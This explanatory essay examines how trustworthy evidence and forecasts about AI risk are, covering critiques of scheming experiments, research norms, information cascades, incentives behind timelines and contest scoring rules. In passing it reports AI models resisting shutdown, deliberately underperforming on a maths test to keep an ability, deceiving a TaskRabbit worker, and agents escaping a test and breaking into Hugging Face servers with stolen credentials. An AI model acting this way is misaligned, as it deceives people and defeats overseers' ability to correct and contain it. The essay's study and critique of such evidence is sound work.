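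They also suspect that an experiment's cover story often makes its result seem alarming. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. That sounds like self-preservation. But if they told a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another was better, it might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

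The authors link these faults to the community itself. They say a small, overlapping set of people wrote most of the papers and belong to a close-knit group that expects very powerful AI soon, which creates a constant risk of groupthink. The authors don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. They have ties to the field themselves, since their institute has helped to fund METR. Their own paper also came out as a preprint.

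#### Replies and further tests

A researcher involved in several of the criticised experiments welcomed the paper and accepted most of it, but argued that the need for controls depends on the question. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, but one clear demonstration may be enough to show that it could carry out some complicated deception. And if a developer says its model always follows the rules, a single violation disproves the claim, even if the test was contrived.

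The same researcher rejected the complaint about human language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose own wishes we can't learn from watching him play a gangster. The researcher replied that people mostly deal with one character, the default assistant, and that what this character tends to want matters a great deal. This seems right, but an experiment that assigns the model a different role needs to show that the result also holds for the default one.

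Hobbhahn gave an example that is harder to explain as obedience. Apollo let models discover that if they did too well on a maths test, their developers would remove their ability to do maths. Nobody told the models to protect that ability, but some deliberately got answers wrong. Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that results like these were existence proofs, and that the strongest forms of scheming hadn't appeared because models weren't yet capable enough.

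The most informative reply to a claim may be a re-test. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI risks, had reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated, and reported on the Alignment Forum in 2025 that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish the task. The forum had no formal reviewers, but its members found the flaw quickly because the original set-up was open to inspection.

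*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a leading machine learning conference, took the critique further with new experiments. One concerned "emergent misalignment", where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. Researchers often use a second AI model to judge the answers. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share rated as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were still rated as misaligned. A study that reports a rate of around 5% may therefore have found little more than the effect of unusual training data.

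They also checked DeceptionBench, a set of test scenarios whose creators reported 97.1% agreement with human judges. But 18% of the scenario prompts lacked the information needed to decide what was true, and high agreement doesn't make those prompts valid tests.

Gupta and colleagues propose that the evidence should match the claim. Showing that a model produces misleading text requires less evidence than showing that this has practical effects, and explaining what inside the model causes it requires still more. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) also argues that researchers should separate what models can do from what they tend to do, and suggests looking for incidents in real use. It describes the existing experiments as limited but still concerning.

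Newer evidence has made the question more pressing. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests in which Summerfield's own institute saw potentially deceptive actions that nobody had specifically requested, although the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributed them to people asking a system to hack and giving it the means. Some of the 2024 and 2025 papers deserve less weight as evidence of how models normally behave, but that does not mean the worry behind them was mistaken.

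### A proposed code of research norms

In July 2026 Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, proposed a written code for safety research. Navaie argues that most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, for which a good average score is enough. But safety researchers often want to show that a system won't do something, even when an adversary provokes it, so the rare failures hidden by an average score matter most.

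The code has eight principles. Researchers should:

1. release their plans, data and code
2. report failures and conflicts of interest along with successes
3. claim no more than the evidence supports
4. get an independent team to try to break any major result
5. keep their data and models available in stable versions
6. invite hostile testing
7. keep a list of what they don't know
8. spell out what a decision-maker may and may not conclude

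Assessors score a paper from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. The requirements increase with the stakes, so an early idea needs little more than honest labelling, while a claim that a company will use to justify releasing a model has to meet all eight.

Navaie tried out parts of this in a pilot of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations and four tested worst cases, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%. The pilot had only one coder, and without a comparison group it can't show whether alignment research is worse than other machine learning research. Even so, the large gap between discussing limitations and citing independent checks fits a community that rewards people for admitting what they don't know but rarely pays anyone to check their claims.

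A separate audit applied the full scoring system to eight well-known papers, and all of them scored zero for full reporting and for accounting of uncertainty. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every group, but the published averages range from 0 to 1, and only the papers on hostile testing and safety evaluation scored near zero. The eighth principle is also called "epistemic hygiene" in one table and "decision relevance" in another. Neither error invalidates the proposal, and readers can spot both by comparing the published figures.

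Researchers might learn to fill in the forms without doing the work, so Navaie suggests random spot checks and a lottery that picks some important claims for outside reproduction. The extra work is a bigger obstacle, because a laboratory that adopted the code alone would slow down while its rivals didn't. Conferences or regulators might have to require the code, or funders might set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent results. Nobody yet knows whether papers that score well under the code are more reliable.

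### Evidence that outsiders can't inspect

Some evidence about AI is private. Company staff see models before release, evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and people in Berkeley hear things from friends. Someone who says "You'd worry more if you had seen what I've seen" may be right, but a listener has no way to tell.

One of the most repeated stories about AI deception dates from 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had posed as a blind person to persuade a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders don't know how much the model was encouraged to lie.

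Private evidence can also go unreported or never be gathered. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through drafts, mostly with appearances in mind. Researchers who expected trouble didn't start certain projects at all, which left no results for outsiders to request.

A reader should treat a claim based on private evidence as testimony, and count ten people who heard it from the same employee as one source. Researchers can make private evidence more useful without publishing it. Under Navaie's code, they could show sensitive files to vetted outsiders, or announce a delayed release and explain why. They could also publish a hash, a short string computed from a file, so that anyone can later confirm the file hasn't changed. Making a dated prediction is even easier. Someone who says an unreleased model will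 alarm people can write down what it will do, and others can check the prediction when the model is released.

### Deference and information cascades

Deference means adopting a view because others hold it, without checking their reasons. Everyone defers on most subjects, and usually should. A biologist who moves into AI safety can't redo every forecast of computing power, and a good forecaster's view will often be more accurate than one the biologist works out alone. The harm comes when a third person counts the forecaster's view and the biologist's copy of it as two independent opinions.

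In an information cascade, people one after another copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, which can happen even when nobody is being foolish. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch worked out the theory in 1992.

Suppose researchers judge, one after another, whether a new safety technique works, and it is equally likely to work or not. Each researcher runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. They see the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own test.

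The first researcher reports what their test showed. The second researcher does the same even if the two tests disagree, because the evidence is then balanced and they go with the new test. Everyone can therefore work out from the two verdicts what both tests showed.

If those two verdicts match, the third researcher knows of two tests that agree. A contrary result from a third test would still leave the count at two to one, so the third researcher gives the same verdict whatever the test shows. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from the third verdict and faces the same choice, as does everyone afterwards. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third researcher is in the same position as the first.

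For each fresh pair, the chance that both tests are right is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The chance that both are wrong is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and in the remaining 4/9 of cases they split and the process restarts. A cascade begins at the first matching pair, so the chance that it is a wrong one is

$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 4/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

After ten people, the chance that a cascade has begun is more than 98%. Once it has, a thousand more researchers won't improve the result, because their own tests no longer affect their verdicts. If 101 researchers instead voted in secret, each going by their own test, the majority would be wrong less than once in 3,000 votes.

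An observer who sees a hundred unanimous verdicts should therefore be 80% confident, the same as after two, but will feel certain if they mistake the verdicts for a hundred separate tests.

The community's habit of stating probabilities is a good defence against cascades. In the example, a third researcher who has seen two positive verdicts should report 89% after a positive test and 67% after a negative one. The researcher would say "yes" in either case, but the next person can work out the test result from the probability and use it, so no cascade forms.

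This works only if people report honest, precise figures and readers know how much of each figure comes from other people. Forecasts are often round numbers with no such explanation. Some members therefore give two estimates: an "independent impression" that leaves out other people's opinions and an "all-things-considered" view that includes them. The first kind is better for combining several people's estimates, because averaging the second counts the same opinions repeatedly.

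No one knows how much of the agreement on AI risk comes from cascades. Unlike the people in the example, real researchers can read one another's arguments and rerun one another's tests. This can break a cascade, as in the shutdown re-test, where someone went back to the original evidence even though citing the result would have been easier.

### Counting independent opinions

Most deference is partial, so the useful question is how many separate opinions a group's agreement is worth. The formula that discounted the signatures on an open letter answers this. It comes from comparing k forecasters, whose errors have equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation r, with m forecasters whose errors are unrelated. Their averages are equally reliable when

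$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)r\bigr) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}, \quad \text{so} \quad m = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Twenty people with r at 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9. The table shows how quickly extra people stop helping.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
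| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The upper limit is 1/r, so even a modest correlation limits what a crowd can add. Adding another insider to the 20 people who count as 1.9 raises the total by about 0.004, while adding an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it by 1. To get that increase, the reader has to give the outsider about a third of the total weight, because giving all 21 people an equal vote would lose most of the benefit.

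Estimating r is hard because it describes people's errors, which can't be inferred from agreement alone. Two excellent forecasters will agree most of the time because they are both right. Estimating r takes many questions with known answers, and long-range questions about AI don't have those yet. A reader can still make a rough count by asking each person for their main reason and grouping those who give the same one. If 15 of 20 people cite the same report, their agreement mostly shows that they found it convincing.

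### Telling copying from a shared response to the same evidence

People may also change their minds together because they have seen the same new evidence. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, came from forecasters who have moved their timelines together. They may be copying one another, or they may all be watching the same results.

- **Timing.** If forecasts move in the days after a new result, and before any prominent person has commented, people are probably reacting to the result. If they move only after a well-known forecaster does, copying is more likely.
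- **Outsiders.** A strong result should also move competent people who don't read the forums. If only members move, the cause may lie in the community, though outsiders can also be slow to notice.
- **Shared oddities.** Teachers catch cheats by looking for identical wrong answers, since there are many ways to be wrong. Two forecasts with the same unusual assumption or arithmetic slip probably have a common source.
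- **Reasons.** Someone who has worked through the evidence can usually say which part of it mattered and what would reverse the change. Someone who copied may know only the conclusion.

None of these is conclusive. A prominent forecaster may be the first to read a new result, and everyone else will then seem to follow even if they are thinking for themselves.

People who respond separately to the same data still aren't fully independent. Many timelines rely on METR's 2025 estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. If the tasks in that study were unrepresentative, every forecast built on it would be off in the same direction, even if the forecasters had never spoken to each other. To address this, someone needs to collect the data again in another way, whereas a reader dealing with copied claims needs to find the first person in the chain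 and ask for their evidence.

The cleanest way to separate forecasters' responses to new evidence from their influence on one another is to plan a test in advance. When a new result comes out, an organiser can ask forecasters for private estimates, then show them one another's figures and ask again. Any change in the first round is a response to the result, and any further change in the second comes from the group. If forecasters also exchange reasons between rounds, some of the second change may be learning, so the organiser should show half the forecasters only the numbers and the other half the arguments as well.

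## What rewards a dramatic or confident forecast, and what punishes it

Money, attention and the fear of looking foolish can make many forecasts move together, just as copying can, but they start earlier, while the forecaster is still deciding what to publish. A forecast of catastrophe has a date, an amount of harm and a degree of confidence, and these pressures don't all affect the same part. For example, a television producer who wants a confident guest may not care whether the guest predicts an AI catastrophe in 2030 or none at all.

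### Fame and accuracy among pundits

The classic evidence that confident forecasts are rewarded comes from politics. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented on politics or economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compares more than 80,000 of these forecasts with what happened. The experts did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends, and those whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

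Tetlock attributed much of this to how people think. "Hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, made worse forecasts than "foxes", who draw on many, and they did especially badly on the distant future. Hedgehogs also make better television guests, because they give clear answers without listing exceptions.

Fame may make people overconfident, or producers may pick people who already are. Either way, frequent media appearances are no reason to trust a person's forecasts. The study is two decades old and was about politics, so it doesn't show how large the effect is among AI forecasters. It also doesn't support either side of the AI debate, since a famous sceptic has the same reasons to sound certain as a famous doomsayer.

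### Who gains from which forecast

| Actor | What brings rewards | Likely push | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forecaster | Attention, and credit for seeing something first | Towards bold, precise claims, though a public record of scores pushes back | Good for political pundits, thin for AI |
| Non-profit | Donations and meetings with officials | Towards a danger that is serious and close but still preventable | Mostly argument and anecdote |
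| Funder | Having backed a cause before others did | Towards whatever view justified the earlier grants | Weak, and some funders pay people who disagree with them |
| Academic | The respect of other academics | Towards caution about dates, at least until the early 2020s | Public statements and the history of the field |
| AI company | Investors, customers, recruits and light regulation | Towards AI that is close, powerful and manageable | Obvious motives, few measurements |
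| Company employee | Salary, shares and good standing | Towards the employer's view, at least in public | Contracts, accounts of internal review, disputed dismissals |
| Journalist | Readers, scoops and prizes | Towards striking claims and striking debunkings | Individual cases |

Safety non-profits and AI companies disagree about the danger of AI, but both have reasons to say it is coming soon. When a company and a non-profit give the same early date, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An academic who worries about seeming gullible has a reason to lean the other way, so the academic and these groups are better checks on each other than the company and the non-profit are.

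Rewards also tend to come before penalties. Someone who predicts in 2026 that AI will transform the world by 2030 gets interviews now, and by 2030 much of the audience will have forgotten who made the prediction. But a forecast for 2030 can fail publicly sooner than one for 2070, which may not be tested until after the forecaster retires. This gives a careful person some reason to avoid early dates.

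Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, has more reason than most to stick with early dates, because they made him well known. Yet he pushed his median back by about a year after publishing the scenario. He then moved it earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" If he had simply forecast whatever drew attention, he probably would not have pushed the date back.

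False alarms also hurt people who have to go back to the same officials every year. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his own difficulty in *Import AI 405*, a 2025 issue of his newsletter. He wanted to be more open about his belief that powerful AI would arrive within a few years. Previously, he had recommended measures that would help whenever it arrived, such as building up outside testing. Mandatory testing or very strict security at AI companies would make more sense if time was short, but could provoke a backlash if it wasn't. If advocates dramatise a particular misuse and it never happens, officials may ignore the next warning.

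Some campaigners prefer not to give dates. In the discussion under *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to*, on the EA Forum, one argues that timelines cause panic and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. That may be good advice for persuading the public, but it also suits an organisation that wants to avoid being proved wrong, because nobody can score a warning without a date.

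Funders get less feedback than anyone else in the table, since few applicants will tell a funder that its view of the world is wrong. But in 2016, before most of its spending on AI, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a staff member's study of old AI forecasts. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the best-known stories exaggerate how bad the hype was. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come in the medium term, partly because the earlier optimism had embarrassed the field.

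Journalists can be rewarded for either alarming or calming stories about AI. *Hype Correction*, an entry for an online journalism award, describes a package of articles in which MIT Technology Review set out to deflate claims about AI. The entry recommends one article, on coding tools, by saying that its findings ran counter to conventional wisdom. An editor who values that will publish whichever kind of story contradicts what most readers believe at the time.

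### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that several pressures were distorting forecasts towards early dates.

Money was one reward for a dramatic forecast. Taylor wrote that people who think both an urgent danger and a distant one are possible put nearly all their effort into the urgent one, so an organisation does better when its cause looks urgent. Taylor also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence runs far ahead of ours, within ten years. In Taylor's view, the survey showed how far the distortion of forecasts had spread.

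Some people who thought human-level AI would probably arrive within 20 years kept some of their reasons secret, because the reasons might help somebody build it sooner. Outsiders can't check those reasons, which helps forecasters who are wrong.

Taylor's third complaint was about how the field treated critics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been saying for years that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, couldn't reason. Researchers replied on Twitter that everybody already knew this and that Marcus was claiming too much credit. Taylor asked why, if everybody knew this, so many people expected human-level AI soon.

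#### The replies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger popular with rationalists, answered that Taylor could have used the same method to "prove" a bias towards late dates, or towards either American political party. Someone looking for motives behind a belief will nearly always find some, whether the belief is true or false, so a list of motives is little evidence either way. Alexander also pointed out that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at non-profits, so the optimism of business executives had little to do with their views.

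Taylor replied that an equally convincing essay about a bias towards late dates would have required lying. Taylor added that although a lawyer can argue anything, courts still hear the cases and find that some are stronger. Another commenter answered that thoughtful readers trying to work out the truth would want to hear both sides, while Taylor's essay had presented only one.

Another reply made a fair case for the other side. According to the commenter, most AI researchers in 2019 thought human-level AI was far away and associated early dates with hype. Those who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, feared another collapse and thought caution more scientific. The commenter listed well-known researchers who had publicly said human-level AI was a long way off, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A young academic who wanted their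 respect had good reason to agree with them.

Secrecy can have the same effect. Suppose a researcher believes that two existing techniques would combine into something powerful. If publishing that argument might bring the danger closer, the researcher may say nothing, while somebody who thinks the techniques are useless can say so freely. The public debate will then contain too many arguments for late dates. As a partial remedy, one commenter suggested that forecasters publish their full range of dates with a probability for each, and say what share of their reasoning rests on arguments they won't disclose, so that readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

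A commenter who worked in AI described how professionals were preparing for the hype to collapse. Some built reputations as sceptics so that their own companies would look sound afterwards. Some, including the commenter, used AI only where it clearly worked. Others moved into governance, hoping to advise regulators once the public turned against the technology, and a few defended the field against all critics. The commenter thought a person could follow any of these plans while saying only true things, by choosing which ones to stress. Checking each statement wouldn't reveal this bias, because it comes from what the speaker leaves out.

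#### What the commenter said six years later

About six years later the same commenter returned to the thread and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic effects. AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that most people underrated the technology. Taylor replied that the boosters had been right about the direction and admitted having underestimated progress, but refused to call exaggerated language "correct". Taylor also stood by a forecast that AI wouldn't improve itself in a sudden, runaway burst before 2037, and said the essay had really been aimed at the local belief that it would.

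In 2019, the people with the clearest motive to exaggerate forecast the next six years more accurately than the people who were proud of their caution. This is only one case, and the boosters may have been right partly by luck. But a reader who dismissed early dates because of who profited from them would have made a worse forecast.

### Planning for an early date without expecting it

Someone who spends all day preparing for AI in 2030 may still think it will probably come later. A paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which one of Taylor's critics cited, gives the main reason. If AI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each extra piece of work is likely to matter more.

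Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance that AI arrives in 5 years and an 80% chance that it arrives in 20. The field has 100 people, so it will have done 500 person-years of work by the early date and 2,000 by the late one. Suppose also that every doubling of the total work removes the same amount of risk. An extra year of work is then worth an amount proportional to 1/W, where W is the total. If p is the probability of each case, a year of work aimed at the early case, compared with one aimed at the late case, is worth

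$$\frac{p_{\text{early}}}{p_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{W_{\text{late}}}{W_{\text{early}}} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{2000}{500} = 1$$

The researcher should be indifferent between preparing for the early case and the late case, even though the late case is four times as likely. If the field grows by 10% a year, the totals become about 610 and 5,730, and preparing for the early case becomes about 2.3 times as valuable as preparing for the late one, even though the researcher still thinks the early case has only a 20% chance of happening.

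Somebody's choice of project is therefore weak evidence of their timeline, and a reader needs to ask for the probability separately. Planners may also mislead themselves into feeling that the early case is likely, after years of discussing it with colleagues who are all preparing for it. As another commenter advised Taylor's readers, it is safer to write down the possible outcomes and their probabilities before considering how much each one matters.

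#### MacAskill and Taylor's counterargument

Even so, the early case may not be the best one to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor (not the Taylor who wrote the 2019 essay), points out that more time also lets the field build up money, train people and understand the problem better. They also argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would go on to do well afterwards, and that the chance of this may depend on when advanced AI arrives. They think others have neglected this consideration.

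Two authors compare three dates by which AI systems might do all AI research without human help. For each date, both guess the chance that the world avoids each of four failures, assuming no takeover happens. The failures are a seizure of power by a tiny group, some other catastrophe, a future run by people with bad values, and a breakdown in how people reflect and bargain over what to do. They multiply the four chances to get a rough value for the future.

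| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The authors think experienced researchers who can start immediately may manage the larger cut, so those researchers should prepare for early dates. Donors should aim nearer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover should perhaps plan for 2045.

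MacAskill and Taylor admit that their numbers are shaky. They call several of them "illegible guesses" and say that estimating on a different day could have changed the order. One product is also wrong, since Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but 2045 still comes last. These problems don't affect their general point that planners leave out half of the calculation if they consider only how neglected the early case is.

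The note also briefly describes a reason for the community to like early dates. If AI arrives soon, it will probably come from companies where many members now work or have friends, and members who invested in those companies will be rich. If it arrives in 2045, the work may have moved to China or to a government project over which members have little influence. An early date therefore makes the community more important, so people should take extra care to check their reasons for believing in one.

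### Pressure on company staff

Employees of AI companies know more than outsiders about the newest systems, and have more to lose by talking about them. For many, the largest potential loss is in the value of their shares, which depends on investors believing that AI will soon be both powerful and profitable. A forecast that progress is about to stall would lower that value, and so would a finding that persuaded a government to stop a release.

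In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who left that year, refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the story came out, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Even if so, the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

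Publication review is a gentler deterrent, which put some OpenAI researchers off starting awkward projects. A more widespread fear of unemployment pushes in the other direction, by discouraging people from voicing doubts about how good AI is. In *The majority AI view* (2025), the technologist Anil Dash argues that very few tech workers believe the hype, but that after hundreds of thousands of layoffs many are afraid to say so. Dash offers no survey, so the "majority" in the title is an impression, though the fear he describes is plausible.

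#### Resignations

Someone who resigns to give a warning often gives up pay, so the warning deserves more weight than a press release. But resigning can also bring rewards. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone within five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called Coxon the "media darling of the moment" and also defended him against people who had spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic, called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, and described him as an entry-level employee although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

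Marcus rejected the forecast but valued Coxon's account of how people at the two companies think. This distinction is sensible, because a person who has worked in both places for three years can report what colleagues believe but has no special knowledge of whether humanity will survive. And since the most worried employees are the most likely to leave, those who quit will sound gloomier than those who stay.

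#### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is harder to judge because the two sides disagree about the reason. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts.

OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further detail.

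Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. The company had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the three researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement.

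Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a rule about confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who annoy management. To judge, outsiders would need to see what the researchers sent, which rule it broke and what happened to others who broke the same rule. Without that information, the dismissals aren't good evidence that OpenAI punishes alarming conclusions.

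The dismissals may still affect what staff say. An employee deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question candidly doesn't know the full story, and has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute that involved an evaluator. Silence is the safer choice unless the company explains exactly what the three did wrong. A month later OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, which suggests that it didn't oppose outside evaluation in general. But METR's work will depend partly on what OpenAI's employees are willing to tell it.

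### Are warnings of doom a form of marketing?

Critics on the left and in the business press have argued that AI companies talk about extinction because it sells. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are saying their own work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment, and that the talk distracts people from damage AI is already doing. Serazio makes the milder claim in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can also advertise the technology's power. Ball says in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the extinction story on everybody else.

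Ball's version doesn't fit the history. Wiener, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were all warning about machines years before the leading AI companies existed, and few of them stood to profit except from book sales. The companies may have spread the story, but they got it from philosophers and web forums.

It is also unclear whether warning that AI might kill people helps to sell it. An AI company can say that its product will transform the economy without mentioning that danger. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, profits from nearly everybody's spending on AI, so he would have an excellent reason to encourage fear if it reliably sold AI. Instead, he has complained repeatedly about talk of doom.

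Jacobin notes that the warnings haven't hurt business. But sales would also have grown if the warnings had no effect, or if they put off a few customers while better products won over many more. To show that the warnings help, somebody would need to compare, for example, what investors offer after a chief executive mentions extinction with what they offer after the same executive mentions only new abilities.

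If AI companies used alarm as advertising, they would presumably welcome more of it from their staff, but former OpenAI employees describe close scrutiny of anything that might look bad. Companies may still want to give the warnings in their own words, so that they can present themselves as the responsible builders. That is plausible, but the marketing theory then covers only statements that the danger is enormous and that the speaker's company is the safest one to handle it. Anthropic's political spending is similarly ambiguous. Helping candidates who want binding rules is an odd way to advertise, but the rules might burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

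The theory is weakest for people who don't work for a company. Hinton said in 2018 that human-level AI was nowhere close. He changed his mind, and in 2023 he left Google so that he could talk freely about the danger. Attention may have encouraged him, but he wasn't promoting a product. Readers have good reason to discount a chief executive's warning when it also makes the company look impressive, but much less reason to discount the same warning from a retired professor.

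### What would show that an incentive changed a forecast

As Alexander said, a motive is easy to find. The simplest way to get better evidence is to follow people whose incentives change. Suppose that staff who leave an AI company raise their average P(doom) from 20% to 35% over the next year, while similar colleagues who stay go from 20% to 25%. Both groups saw the same news, so something else must explain the extra ten points. Leavers may finally be able to say what they think. But they may have left because they were already growing more worried, or their new employers may like worried people.

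Researchers can avoid much of this problem by studying changes whose timing has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. When a company goes public, for example, its staff typically all become free to sell their shares on dates set in advance. If those who sold everything then changed their forecasts and those who couldn't sell didn't, the shares would be a likely cause. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers compared people by how much they were allowed to sell rather than how much they chose to sell. A funder could run an even cleaner test by drawing lots among applicants it rated about equally and asking winners and losers for forecasts a year later.

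Measuring pressure to stay silent requires a different test. Alexander proposed asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, but people may not admit that either. Survey researchers sometimes use a list experiment instead. Half of a company's staff see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "My company underestimates the danger from its models." Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of the staff agree with the extra statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer. If only 15% will say so under their own names, that suggests about 25% of the staff are keeping quiet.

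The method needs a lot of people. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, then with 100 people in each half the estimate of 40% could easily be off by 28 points. With 1,000 in each half, the margin falls to about 9 points. A sample that large is feasible at a large company but impossible at most safety non-profits.

None of these tests would detect an incentive that works by selection. A funder can give all its money to people who were already worried, and an AI company can hire people who already think the danger is manageable. No one changes their mind or hides an opinion, but the average forecast in each group still depends on who was funded or hired. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to ask for forecasts from the people the funder turned down and those the company didn't hire.

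## How the rules of a prediction contest change what people report

Many public AI timelines come from contests or from sites that rank forecasters, and the rules sometimes reward people for reporting something they don't believe. It is hard to measure how a salary or a friendship affects a forecast, but contest incentives are easier to study because the organisers publish them as rules, and anyone can work out which forecast the rules reward most.

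### A score that rewards honesty

The most common way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

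Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 0.7 and reports r. The expected loss is

$$0.7(1-r)^2 + 0.3r^2 = 0.21 + (r-0.7)^2$$

Suppose a contest scores forecasts by squared error, and a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, while reporting 1.0 gives an expected loss of 0.30. The expected loss is lowest when the report matches the belief. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

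The rule rewards honest forecasts because it squares the difference between forecast and outcome. If the penalty were the unsquared difference, someone who believed an event was 70% likely would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so forecasters would do better by claiming certainty.

Metaculus, the forecasting website, scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes overconfidence more. Its *Scores FAQ* shows that raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

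Even under a proper scoring rule, people can improve their average by choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should, to protect that average, skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Two people's averages are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions.

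### Ten people and one prize

Proper scoring rules work when organisers pay each forecaster according to their own score. Most contests only reward the people at the top.

Suppose ten people all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and whoever has the best Brier score on that one question wins a prize, with ties broken by lot. If all ten report 0.70, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one of them reports 0.71 instead, that person wins if the event happens, 70% of the time. Someone who reports 0.69 instead wins if it doesn't happen, 30% of the time. Exaggerating the shared view or leaning against it therefore gives a person a better chance of winning than reporting honestly, even if they know nothing that the others don't.

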